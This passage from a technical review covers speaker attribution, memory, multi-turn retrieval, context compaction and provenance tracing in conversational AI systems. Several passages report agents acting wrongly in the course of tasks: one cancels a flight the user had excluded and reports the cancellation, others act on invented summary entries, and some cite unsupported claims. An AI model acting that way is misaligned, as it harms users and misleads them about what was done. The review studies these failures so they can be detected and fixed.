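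Internally, 13 of the models processed assistant messages in a clearly different way from the other two kinds, including all seven models that recognised their own messages. Li and colleagues then altered a small part of the internal processing in six of the seven, so that an assistant message looked like a user message to the rest of the model. The models almost entirely stopped recognising the message as their own. The opposite change made them identify users' messages as their own, though the effect was slight in some models. The messages were labelled correctly throughout, so a model can confuse the speakers even when the software around it works correctly.

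Small changes in that software can also have a large effect. Qwen3.8-27B's standard format adds an empty reasoning block to each earlier assistant message. When Li and colleagues used a built-in option to leave the block out, the probability that the model recognised its own message fell from 0.79 to 0.10. If the model could reason before answering, it still recognised 63% of its own messages. In cases like Dwyer's, the model and the harness may therefore both contribute to the error. A harness could label every message correctly but format the history in a way that makes the labels hard for the model to use.

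### Conversations with several people

The label "user" identifies a speaker only if there is one user. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants in settings such as households, meetings and shared cars. They point out that the standard conversation format has a single "user" role for all human input. The studies describe assistants that linked one person's history to another, merged several people's beliefs, and let a bystander's remark change someone else's request.

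*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory systems can keep track of who said what in simulated workplace chats. The right answer can depend on who is asking. For example, a "token" is a piece of text in a discussion about language models, but a kind of credential to a colleague who designs login systems. Many memory systems were built for one user and replace an old statement when a new one conflicts with it. In a group, the two statements may come from people who disagree, so the system should keep both and record who made each.

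The best system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. That figure understates how well such systems do in practice, because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a simpler system had got wrong. The comparison between systems is more informative. A plain keyword search over the original messages scored 43.2% and beat four of the five specialised memory systems. Most errors happened because the system never found the message with the answer, which suggests that processing the messages in advance often did more harm than good.

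In spoken conversations, models must also tell voices apart. *HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 speech models on recordings with about four speakers each. A typical question asks which of five phrases came from the same speaker as a given phrase. For some questions, the researchers made a second version of the recording in which a different speaker's voice says one of the sentences. The words stay the same but the correct answer changes, so a model that relies on what each person is likely to say will get at least one version wrong.

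On questions about who said what, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.2% right with the original recordings, but appears to have got both versions right only 47.6% of the time. For GPT-4o's audio model, the figures were 80.0% and 15.7%. A high score on ordinary recordings can therefore come largely from guessing well. *Still Between Us?* (2026) uses a similar method for voice assistants, pairing recordings in which a third person interrupts the user with matching ones in which the user's voice speaks all the words.

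### What a checker needs to see

Suppose the assistant in the earlier warranty example makes four claims in a reply. The table shows how a checker would judge them depending on what material it is given. The checker accepts users' word only for things they are in a position to know.

| Claim | Where it came from | Documents only | Documents and a transcript without speaker labels | Documents and a labelled transcript |
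|---|---|---|---|---|
| You bought the laptop in March 2025 | The user | Unsupported | Supported | Supported |
| Students get free batteries | The user, who may be wrong | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| You use the laptop mainly for games | Nobody | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| You asked me to book a collection | The assistant's own earlier turn | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

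When the checker has only the documents, it flags the one sound claim along with the three faulty ones. It flags the assistant's use of anything personal, so a flag doesn't show whether the assistant has misused the user's words. A developer who got tired of the flags and set the checker to ignore personal claims would then miss the invented ones.

An unlabelled transcript fixes the false alarm but creates a worse problem. The checker finds the request for a collection in the conversation and passes the claim, even though the assistant wrote the request. For the same reason, Dwyer's assistant would pass a check on whether he had asked it to deploy the article.

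The checker also needs the user's question to see that "Yes, many of them were angry" accepts a claim about border controls. To show that the user's assumption is false, the checker needs a source on the subject, such as the party's published position. Without one, it can report only that the user made the assumption and that nothing confirms it. In cases like those in Waqas and colleagues' study, the checker also needs the function calls and tool outputs, because the mistake may appear only in what the model did.

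Speaker labels should come from a log of what each person typed or said, because if the harness has assigned a message to the wrong speaker, a checker that reads the same history will repeat the error. In a group, the labels should give each person's name or account, not just "user". Using an ordinary program to look up the speaker in that log is also safer than having an LLM judge infer the speaker from the conversation, since the judge may confuse speakers too.

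Systems should also record where each stored memory came from. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) describes a system for group chats that saves the original messages with their speakers' names and links each note it derives from them to its source. Sun and colleagues propose marking everything stored about a user as stated, inferred from identified evidence, or generated without evidence. The note about an "urban professional lifestyle" would then be marked as inferred or generated without evidence, and a checker could reject any later reply that presented it as something the user had said.

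## What happens as the conversation grows and its context is replaced?

A reply at turn 60 can go wrong for reasons that don't exist at turn 1. The history may contain the assistant's own mistakes. New search results may have replaced the passages behind an earlier claim, and a summary may have replaced the early turns.

### Errors carried forward

*HalluHard*, the February 2026 benchmark that requires models to cite references, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A language model playing the user writes a follow-up question to each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three turns.

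For law, research and medicine, a program extracts cited claims. The judge searches the web for each source, reads its full text where it can (including PDFs), and decides whether the reference exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim fails if either verdict is negative. In one example, a model cited SimpleQA, a real set of factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference passes the first check but fails the second, because SimpleQA's questions are required to have answers that don't change over time.

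The judge fails a reference if any detail in the citation is wrong, such as the year, and it counts partial support for a claim as none. On about 120 claims that two postgraduate students had checked, it agreed with their consensus 97.0% of the time about references but only 87.9% of the time about content. In coding, where citations are rare, the judge reads the whole answer and fails it if the code uses a package or function that doesn't exist.

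The table shows the share of claims that failed, or of whole answers for coding.

| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% |

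Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but it failed in about 30% of cases. The published scores only cover models released through December 2025, so they are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

On research questions, web search cut Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the source they cited. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A user is unlikely to notice these unsupported claims, because the links lead to real papers on the right subject.

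### Are later turns worse?

Failure rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine, but fell in coding. *HalluHard* attributes the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes. Some direct evidence supports this. On research questions, models later repeated between 3.7% and 20.5% of the wrong references in their first answers, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had the highest rate, repeating 34 of 166.

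Most wrong references weren't repeated, though, so repetition can explain only part of the rise. The questions also became narrower. The model writing the follow-ups was told to be "specific and focused", and a more specific question about a legal case or a paper needs rarer facts. In a separate test, models tended to guess about obscure papers and artworks that exist, but more often admitted not knowing about invented ones. In coding, conversations typically went from "build X" to "fix this function", which gives the model fewer chances to invent things. Narrower questions could therefore have raised the failure rate in the other three domains and lowered it in coding.

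Measuring how much the conversation itself contributes would require asking each follow-up question again without the earlier turns. Neither *HalluHard* nor MTRAG includes that comparison.

### Evidence that changes between turns

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) turned 750 questions that each require several facts into conversations in which the user gives one clue per turn. They compared the results with those from asking each original question all at once. The study covers ten language models and seven search methods, in about 1.5 million simulated conversations.

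The system runs a new search before every reply. The model receives the whole dialogue so far, but only the passages from the latest search.

One of the questions asks when a "Real Housewives" series began. The series is the one from the largest city in the state where the radio station WEKL transmits. The search used only the latest user turn.

| Turn | User's clue | What the search found | Assistant's reply |
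|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants to know when a series started | Five irrelevant pages | Asks which series |
| 2 | It's a "Real Housewives" series | Pages on the New York and Atlanta series, among others | Gives both starting dates and picks New York's |
| 3 | It's from the largest city of the state | The same five irrelevant pages | Asks which state |
| 4 | The state is where WEKL transmits | A page on WEKL and general pages on the United States | Atlanta's series, 7 October 2008 |

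The last answer is correct, but the system retrieved the page with the date at turn 2, and nothing it found at turn 4 is about the series. The model must have taken the date from its own earlier reply or from its training. A checker that has only the turn 4 passages will mark the date as unsupported, while one that also has the turn 2 passages can confirm it. By turn 6 or turn 20, the latest passages could lack support for most of what the assistant has said, even if earlier passages supported it.

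Handa and Azad measured how often this could matter. Recall here means the share of the passages needed for the answer that appear in a search's top five results.

| Searches counted | Whole question at once | Conversation, searching with the latest turn | Conversation, searching with all the user's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average search | 56.7% | 27.1% | 30.8% |
| Last search | 56.7% | 43.2% | 51.3% |
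| All searches combined | 56.7% | 61.0% | 55.8% |

When the system searched with only the latest turn, it found 61.0% of the needed passages over the whole conversation, more than when the question was asked all at once. But the last search found only 43.2%, so a substantial part of the evidence was no longer visible by the end. Searching with all the user's turns joined together greatly narrows this gap, but it also makes the query longer and less focused, which hurt the one method based on simple keyword matching.

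### Why finding all the evidence wasn't enough

The answers also got worse. Handa and Azad scored them by word overlap with the correct answer. On average, the score fell by 11.7% when the system searched with all the user's turns and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest. The scoring favored the conversations, because it counted the best answer from any turn, while a question asked in full in a single turn got only one attempt.

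To see whether poor searching was the cause, they compared the 54,876 pairs in which the search had found every needed passage for both the single question and the conversation. The conversations still scored only 62.1 out of 100, while the single questions scored 73.7. They conclude that models have trouble combining evidence that arrives at different turns.

Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. The searches had found everything at some point, but the model could read only the latest passages when it answered. For anything older, it depended on what its earlier replies had preserved. About 41% of those replies were requests for clarification, which usually preserve very little.

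Missing passages probably don't explain all of the loss. These pairs come from the runs that searched with all the user's turns, where the last search usually found most of the evidence. Models also scored lower in conversation when they had no documents, falling from 23.0 to 19.0. Running the same conversations with every earlier passage left in the context would show how much of the loss comes from the missing passages.

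The loss ranged from 4.0 points for Gemma-4-31B to 19.0 for Qwen3-14B. Across all the conversations with retrieval, the gap between a system's good and bad runs on the same question grew from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while the good runs lost only 1.9. A developer who tries each conversation once could easily miss the problem.

One fix is to repeat all the clues in a final turn, which prompts a new search for all of them together. In a test with three language models, this recovered at least 92% of the lost score for three of the search methods, which all start by picking out names or keywords from the query. For the other four methods, it recovered between 7% and 39%. A checker can avoid its side of the problem more easily if the system stores the passages from every turn and records which turn each came from.

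### How compaction works

In the conversations above, the model could still read every earlier message. Once a system compacts the conversation, it can't. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, describe the usual procedure for agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools:

1. The conversation grows past a set length.
2. The system sends the older turns, along with any previous summary, to a language model that acts as the compressor.
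3. The compressor writes a new summary, often as short entries under headings such as "Decisions" and "Open TODOs".
4. The system removes the older turns. It keeps the original instructions and the latest exchange word for word.
5. The agent carries on from the instructions, the summary and the latest exchange. At the next compaction, this summary is part of what the compressor has to shorten.

The removed turns may survive in a log, but the model can't read them unless the software gives it a way to.

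The summary usually contains more than a record of what happened. Of 29 compaction prompts that Min and Chen collected from widely used agent systems, 21 include instructions to list decisions or next steps. The compressor has to infer some of these, and it writes them in the same style as the facts. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) argue in *Beyond Compaction* that the original turns show how a tool's output led to a decision and then an action, while a prose summary turns this into a story and loses the links.

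### How "the user thinks the limit is 50" becomes "the limit is 50"

Suppose a customer wants to order prints from a photo shop that accepts up to 100 photos per order. At turn 3, the customer mentions a limit of 50. The system then compacts the conversation twice.

| Stage | What the context contains | Whose claim it is | How certain it sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 3 | "I think the limit is 50 photos, but I might be wrong" | The user's | Unsure |
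| First summary | The user thinks the limit is 50 | The user's | Fairly sure |
| Second summary | The limit is 50 | Not stated | Certain |
| Turn 60 | "You'll need two orders for your 80 photos, because the limit is 50" | The assistant's | Certain |

Each step seems like a reasonable way to save a few words, but the compressor that writes the second summary doesn't have access to turn 3, so it can't restore the user's doubt. Anyone who reads the second summary can't tell whether the number came from the customer, the shop's help page or the assistant's guess, and the customer ends up paying for a second delivery.

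If a checker compares the reply at turn 60 with the second summary, it will mark the claim about the limit as supported. If it uses the first summary instead, it will find only the user's opinion behind the claim, and users aren't in a position to know a shop's limits. The help page would show that the claim is false.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the limit had come from the help page but the summary listed the user as its source, the assistant might ignore a reliable figure. An entry like "Limit of 50 per order: user's guess at turn 3, not checked" would prevent both mistakes with only a few more words.

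### What summaries lose

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 2,000 invented facts about drugs, such as how strongly compound DRG-0042 binds to a certain target. The model then compressed the facts from about 111,000 characters to about 3,000. Asked about 20 of them chosen at random, it answered 40% correctly and said it no longer had the information for the other 60%. With the facts still in its context, the model had answered almost perfectly, even when there were 7,000 of them.

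The 40% score probably came from a lucky sample of 20. Keeping 40% of 2,000 facts would mean fitting 800 of them into about 3,000 characters, which leaves fewer than four characters each, and a single value such as "47.3" takes four. Far less than 40% can have survived unless the invented values followed a pattern that a summary could state as a rule. In another test in the same paper, the same model scored 0% after compression of only five, ten or twenty times.

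The absence of wrong answers is also limited reassurance, because with only 20 questions the error rate could still be as high as about 14%. The facts were unusual too. A model can't guess a number for a compound that doesn't exist, so it has little choice but to report that the number is missing.

A second experiment by Zahn and Chana used facts that a model can guess at. They wrote an 88-turn conversation about a software project that mentioned 20 unusual requirements once each, for example that the program should retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. After one round of compaction, the model still had 91% of them. After two rounds it had 62%, and after three 46%. This time it gave no sign that anything was missing and used the usual defaults instead. In a long conversation that's the more worrying result, because "the program retries three times" sounds like an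 ordinary statement about the project, although nobody in the conversation said it.

In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that omissions made up about 90% of the compaction failures they examined in agents that browse the web or write code. In one case, the agent had three candidate answers and had partly confirmed the correct one. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never went back to the correct answer. An ordinary faithfulness check would pass this summary, since everything in it could be accurate. Catching the omission would require knowing which of the missing facts the agent was going to need.

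### What summaries add

Summaries can also introduce errors. In another case from Chen and colleagues, a user wanted a function removed from one file but kept in a second. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove it "from everywhere", and the agent broke the program.

Min and Chen counted how many entries in 667 summaries had no source. They accepted only the agent's tool outputs and the previous summary as sources, and used a separate model to judge the entries.

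| Section of the summary | Unsupported | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pending user asks | 86.1% | 1,384 |
| Open TODOs | 67.7% | 2,600 |
| Decisions | 21.0% | 4,270 |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% | 4,183 |
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% | 14,444 |
| Whole summary | 17.9% | 26,881 |

These shares overstate the problem. The judge often marked entries that had a source as unsupported, which is why Min and Chen call the figures upper bounds. The user's instruction also didn't count as a source, so an entry that only repeated it would be unsupported. Such entries must account for much of the 86.1%. In a sample checked for accuracy, unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% against 92.2%).

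The entries without a source still caused failures. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent failed by carrying out something written in the summary, and in 22 of those 29, no tool output supported the entry. In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out. In two of three runs, the agent failed the task by deleting the meditation line instead of changing the answer to "no". It succeeded in the third run with the same entry, so the entry made the mistake more likely but not certain.

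Chen and colleagues mostly found omissions, and the apparent conflict with these results may come partly from how the two studies classify errors. In another of Min and Chen's tasks, a user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became an instruction to send "the comma-separated movie list", so the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. This error could be classified as an unsupported instruction, because the user never asked for the whole list to be sent, or as an omission, because the summary left out the condition "as per their request". "The limit is 50" could also go in either category.

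### Do agents need the history?

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, argue that long histories are mostly a waste of money. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, compacting the history whenever it reached a limit, and tested progressively smaller limits. Compared with keeping the full history, accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus 4.5 and −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT 5.6 Sol. Even with compaction after every action, Opus 4.5 fixed software bugs about as well as it did with the full history, and GPT 5.6 Sol scored only two points lower.

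This is good evidence that frequent compaction needn't ruin an agent's work, at least with strong models. It is weaker evidence about attribution, because the tests measure whether the agent completed the task. If someone had said "I think the limit is 50" and the limit really was 50, an agent that had forgotten where the number came from would still pass. In the coding tasks, the edited files also stay on disk, so an agent that forgets what it did can check them, whereas a remark like that one exists only in the conversation.

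Performance drops more on some other tasks. In Min and Chen's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1% of one set of tasks with the full history and 76.8% with ordinary summaries. But on a set of office tasks, MiniMax-M3 did slightly better with summaries (84.2%) than without them (82.1%).

Belcak and colleagues accept that compaction loses information. An agent that sees thousands of coin tosses can't keep every result in a short summary, so it will eventually fail when asked for a particular one. They propose storing every message outside the context and letting the agent search for what it needs. They therefore claim that the history doesn't have to be in the context, which is compatible with keeping all of it for checking.

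### Checking a summary before using it

Min and Chen address this by deleting entries that have no source. After the compressor writes a summary, their program finds the tool outputs most relevant to each entry. A judge then estimates the probability that the entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary. The program removes entries below 50% and leaves the rest unchanged. The share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, at a cost of less than $0.002 per task.

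The program would need changes before it could protect a conversation with a user. Every test task had a single instruction that stayed in view. In a longer conversation, no tool output would support a fact that only the user had mentioned, such as a penicillin allergy, so the program might delete it. Min and Chen say that earlier user messages would have to count as sources, but they haven't tested this.

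The photo shop example shows another weakness. If the previous summary says "the user thinks the limit is 50" and the new one says "the limit is 50", the judge could accept the new entry because the number appears in the previous summary. The entry would then have a source in every later round. A safer check would compare each entry with the original turns to confirm that the speaker and the degree of certainty are still the same.

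Chen and colleagues test a summary against what the agent does next. While the compressor works, the agent continues for a few steps with the full history. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans that those steps relied on, and the system repairs the summary if any are missing. This check can catch omissions, which a search for unsupported entries can't. The method raised accuracy by 1.3 to 8.8 points with two fairly small open models.

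The method works because most of the observed errors showed up within about three steps. But a user may ask about something from turn 3 at any time, and this can't be predicted from the agent's next few steps.

### Keeping the original words

Semenov and Dorofeev shorten the history by deleting parts of it, without summarizing any. The agent marks each stretch of its work as either gathering information or taking action, and notes which information each action relied on. When the context gets too long, a fixed rule deletes material in order, starting with the oldest actions, since their effects are already saved elsewhere. The rule never deletes what the user wrote, so "I think the limit is 50 photos, but I might be wrong" would stay in the context, still attributed to the user and still marked as uncertain.

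Some model-written text still remains. Each time the agent finishes gathering information, it writes a short description of what it learned, which can outlast the search results it came from. If the agent writes "the limit is 50" there without its source, the problem returns. The main evidence for the method is one session in which an agent completed 89 tasks in a row with no measurable loss of accuracy. That result is encouraging for agents, but the session didn't test whether anyone could still trace the agent's claims to their sources.

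Zahn and Chana propose storing each fact as a separate record with a subject, a relation, a value and a note of where it came from. In their tests, this system found every fact that compaction had lost. However, they were testing their own system, and each fact had a single correct value. When people phrased questions in unexpected ways, 20% of lookups failed. Conversations also produce disagreements, such as when a customer says 50 and a help page lists 100. The system looks up each record by its subject and relation, so it would need a way to keep both values. A language model also has to extract the records from the conversation, and it could drop "I think" just as a compressor does.

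A searchable log of the whole conversation is the most complete safeguard, but it only helps if something prompts the assistant to search it. An entry that reads "The limit is 50" looks like a settled fact, so the assistant has no reason to look further before it tells the customer to place two orders. If the entry gives the speaker and the turn number, the assistant can see that the figure is a guess, and a checker can go straight to turn 3.

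## How can a claim be traced back through several turns?

If nobody recorded where a claim came from, a program can try to work it out afterwards from the transcript. Most such programs do contributive attribution, which means looking for the text that led the model to write the claim. Researchers designed most of these programs for one document and one reply, and in a conversation the programs tend to stop before reaching the claim's original source.

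### Scoring the whole context at once

ContextCite deletes sentences from the context at random and measures how the probability of the response changes. It can also do this for one statement in the response, using the probability of that statement given the context, the query and everything the model wrote before it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that this can miss the source of a statement that follows from an earlier one. Suppose the context gives a man's year of birth and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the year from the context lowers the probability of the first sentence but may hardly affect the second, because "born in 1990" is still in the model's own reply. ContextCite could then find no source for the man's age.

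Each round of deletion requires another run of the model. The number of rounds needed grows slowly with the length of the context (roughly as k log d, if k of the d sentences matter), and 32 are usually enough. An attribution with 32 rounds still takes about 32 times as much computation as the reply.

Attention-based methods need less computation. As a language model writes each token (a short piece of text), it gives every earlier token a weight that controls how much information it takes from that token. Many components, called attention heads, do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The simplest method averages the weights across heads, and it works well for some models but badly for others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows one reason. When a model listed the distances of three field goals in an American football game, one head gave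 high weights to those three numbers in the context, while two others focused on text that seemed unrelated.

Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. The score of a source s is

score(s) = Σ θ_h · Attn_h(s), summed over all heads h,

where Attn_h(s) is the attention that head h pays to s while the model writes the statement, and θ_h is the learned weight for that head. Learning the weights takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Scoring a new statement then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the results are about as good as those from repeated deletion.

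*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scores each word, with negative scores for text that made the response less likely.

### Why one pass stops at the restatement

In the warranty example, the policy is in the system prompt and the user gives the purchase date at turn 1. At turn 4 the assistant says that the laptop is covered until March 2027, and at turn 12 it writes "you have until March 2027 to claim". To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that it writes March 2027 at turn 12 when, and only when, its context includes either turn 4 or both the policy and the purchase date. Each deletion round removes each of these three items (turn 4, the policy and the purchase date) with a probability of one half.

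| Text | Chance of "March 2027" with it | Chance without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's turn 4 | 100% | 25% | 75 points |
| The purchase date | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| The policy | 75% | 50% | 25 points |

The assistant's restatement scores three times as high as either original source. Attention has a similar bias, because a model that can copy the finished date from turn 4 gains little from attending to the policy again. Tang and colleagues, who developed Tokengeist, call this failure "provenance collapse".

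The same thing happens inside a single long response, and Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, fix it by passing influence along. They record how much each piece of generated text draws on everything before it, and scale the shares so that they add up to 1. Suppose "He is 34 years old" takes 90% of its influence from "He was born in 1990" and only 2% directly from the context sentence with the birth year. If the statement about his birth takes 80% of its influence from that context sentence, the total is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. With all the direct shares in a matrix A, the totals over paths of every length are

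A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up direct and indirect paths in a similar way for models that also read images.

### How Tokengeist works

Tokengeist applies this idea to conversations, but it follows a few strong links instead of adding up every path. It builds a provenance graph, in which each point is a turn and each link runs from a turn to an earlier one it depends on.

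1. **Score.** The program takes the claim and scores every sentence in the earlier turns, using any single-pass method. A turn's score is the highest score of any sentence in it:

   score(turn) = max(scores of its sentences).

2. **Select.** It keeps the three highest-scoring turns. It can also discard turns below a minimum score, but the default minimum is 0.

3. **Continue or stop.** The next step depends on who produced the turn:
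   - At a user or system turn, the program stops, because the text came from outside the model.
   - At an assistant turn, it goes back to step 1, with the whole turn in place of the claim and only the turns before it as possible sources.
   - At a tool result, it adds a fixed link with a score of 1.0 to the assistant turn that made the call, then continues from there. The model didn't write the result, so there is no attention to read.

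4. **Prune.** The program goes at most eight links deep, then removes weak links. It keeps a link from turn v to turn u only if

   s(v, u) ≥ 0.85 × s*,

   where s(v, u) is the link's score and s* is the highest score of any link from v.

The threshold is relative because attention scores are small, typically between 0.01 and 0.15, and their scale varies from turn to turn. If the strongest link from one turn scores 0.10, the others must score at least 0.085 to be kept.

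In the warranty example, the first step keeps only turn 4, because the other two scores are far below 85% of the highest. The program then checks what turn 4 depends on. The assistant needed both the policy and the purchase date to work out March 2027, so deleting either one now has the same large effect. The program keeps both links and stops at the user's turn and the system prompt.

### The airline refund

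In the airline conversation described earlier, the agent promises the insurance refund at turn 28. Tokengeist traces this claim through the following turns.

| Turn | Who produced it | What it contains | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Assistant | The claim about the refund | Scores the earlier turns |
| 24 | Assistant | A decision that the customer is eligible | Scores the turns before 24 |
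| 23 | Customer | A health reason for cancelling | Stops |
| 9 | Tool | A record with an insurance field | Follows the link to the call that requested it |
| 3 | Customer | The customer's user ID, which began the lookups | Stops |

The single-pass method gives its highest score to turn 27, a cancellation notice unrelated to insurance, and misses turns 23 and 3.

### How well the tracing works

Tang and colleagues tested the method on MTCABench, a benchmark of 3,970 claims and other short spans from assistant turns in 685 conversations. Of these conversations, 109 come from ConFETTI, a collection of dialogues in which an assistant calls functions. The other 576 come from TauBench, in which GPT-4.1 serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Each span has a reference graph of the turns it depends on, and the longest path in any graph has 17 links.

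The main measure is source recall, the share of the original sources that a method reaches. With averaged attention, a single pass reached between 11% and 38% of the sources, and Tokengeist reached between 82% and 94%, depending on the dataset and on which of four small open models was used. The next table gives averages over those models. "Link F1" combines the share of reference links that the method finds with the share of its links that are correct.

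| Method, with averaged attention | ConFETTI: source recall | ConFETTI: link F1 | TauBench: source recall | TauBench: link F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 33.7% | 38.4 | 15.4% | 18.8 |
| Single pass, plus links from tool results to calls | 52.0% | 56.7 | 16.2% | 30.4 |
| Tokengeist | 91.9% | 70.3 | 86.9% | 52.5 |

The fixed rule about tools (middle row), which any method could adopt, accounts for over half of the gain in link F1 on ConFETTI but almost none of the gain in source recall on TauBench, where the paths are longer.

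Source recall somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it doesn't penalize wrong turns in the graph. When Tokengeist used plain text similarity instead of attention, it still found 76.5% of the original sources on TauBench, but its link F1 was only 14.7. Even with attention, link F1 was 52.5, so a typical graph has many missing or wrong links. Results also depend on the scoring method. With AttnTrace, a noisier attention-based method, Tokengeist's source recall ranged from 38.3% to 91.8%.

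Tokengeist also helps when ContextCite replaces attention as the scoring method, raising average link F1 from 38.1 to 65.8 on ConFETTI and from 17.1 to 48.6 on TauBench.

The results suggest that distance and restatement both affect whether a single pass finds an early source. On TauBench, for sources within four turns of the claim, single-pass attention found 59.1% of those one link away but only 21.0% of those two or three links away. For sources one link away but ten or more turns back, it found 18.6%. Tang and colleagues argue that the number of links matters much more than distance, but their comparison relies on sources at least four links away and within four turns, a group they admit is too small to interpret.

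### Who drew the reference graphs

GPT-5.4 chose the spans and drew the first set of reference graphs; no person drew one from scratch. An automatic check found formal defects in 18.9% of them, such as a quotation that didn't appear in the cited turn or a link to a later turn. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 of these graphs and accepted 95%, including some with minor faults. They independently gave the same rating in 64 cases. They report a mean kappa of 0.97, but it is based on their ratings after they had discussed the other 36 cases, so it doesn't measure independent agreement.

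The researchers then improved the instructions and had three newer OpenAI models redraw every graph. For most spans, the final graph contains exactly the same turns as another model's graph. One researcher compared the candidates for the 52 most disputed spans without knowing which model had drawn each one. All the final graphs pass the formal checks.

This is a reasonable procedure for a benchmark of this size, but the 95% figure applies to GPT-5.4's first graphs, not the final set. The four models also come from one company, so they may share mistakes that a vote among them can't reveal.

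The graphs record which earlier turns a span needed, as judged from the transcript. They don't show what happened inside the model that wrote the span. On TauBench, a small open model reads a conversation that GPT-4.1 wrote, so the attention shows where the small model finds the information. This lets Tokengeist work on transcripts from closed systems but weakens any claim about what caused the reply.

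To test whether this matters, the researchers had two of the open models rewrite the assistant turns and then trace their own words. Tokengeist still did much better than a single pass. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, link F1 on TauBench rose from 32.1 to 58.7. These spans were easier than average because the researchers kept only those whose whole path the model had reproduced.

They also checked 36 of Llama's turns to see whether attention measured after a turn was written matches attention during writing. It matched almost exactly when the program restored the original system prompt. Without that prompt, the three highest-scoring turns were the same in at most 8.3% of cases. A developer who wants to trace an assistant's own attention therefore needs to save the exact input, including the parts users never see.

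### Costs and failures

Following three turns at each of eight steps could require thousands of attributions, but most paths end quickly, and the graphs average about 7 turns on ConFETTI and 18 on TauBench. With averaged attention on one data-centre graphics chip, tracing a span on ConFETTI took about 0.6 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for a single pass. A trace on TauBench took about 1.2 seconds with averaged attention, but with ContextCite it took 70 seconds on average and nearly 14 minutes in the worst case.

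With its default settings, Tokengeist also cannot report that a claim has no source. Attention scores are never negative, so a minimum of 0 excludes nothing, and the relative threshold is based on the strongest link's score, so that link always passes. If the assistant invents a discount, the program will still return a path to some earlier turn. A minimum above 0 would help, but scores vary so much between turns that it would be hard to choose one.

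Treating user turns as origins can also cause errors. Suppose the assistant says without a source that collection is free, the user replies "since collection is free, please send someone", and the assistant later repeats the claim. A trace back from there stops at the user's turn and may attribute the assistant's unsourced claim to the user. A compaction summary could cause the same error if the software inserts it as a user message.

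Tokengeist finds turns more reliably than it finds the relevant words within them, so a person may still have to search a long tool result by hand. Nearly all the long paths in MTCABench include tool calls, so the results may not apply to conversations without tools.

### An origin may not support the claim

In one ConFETTI conversation, a user asks an assistant to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrects the request to the hotel only, "not the flight". The assistant cancels the flight anyway and reports the cancellation. The reference graph traces that report to the first request, which explains the mistake, but the path doesn't include the correction, which shows that it was a mistake.

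Tokengeist is much better at finding the turns that led to an error than at finding the evidence that would have corrected it. For spans labelled as hallucinations, it scored an F1 of 0.657 on the first task, against 0.155 for a single pass with the same attention scores. On the second, it scored 0.281, slightly below the single pass at 0.296. Signed scores like those in DeltaTrace might help find the correcting evidence, because the user's correction should have made the assistant's report less likely.

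An accurate trace can also end at a turn that couldn't support the claim. In the airline example, one path ends at the customer's user ID, which explains how the agent found the booking but isn't evidence of insurance. The evidence is the tool result at turn 9, partway along the path. Whether insurance pays a full refund for a health reason also depends on the airline's policy. The recorded conversations in MTCABench don't include the policies, and under the annotation instructions, claims that restate a policy count as untraceable. A trace could therefore match the reference graph perfectly and still omit the policy that the refund depends on.

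Tang and colleagues warn that a recovered path doesn't prove a response true. It is more useful as the first of two steps, in which a program finds the likely sources and a checker then decides whether they support the claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on single questions, 1,000 from each of two datasets. They had Llama 3 8B judge whether its own answers were correct, and it did substantially better when given only the sources that ContextCite ranked highest than when given the whole context.

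In a conversation, the checker would also need the claim's explicature and a rule about which turns count as support. In the photo shop example, a good trace would lead from turn 60 back to the customer's guess at turn 3. Under rule B, that guess can't support a claim about the shop.

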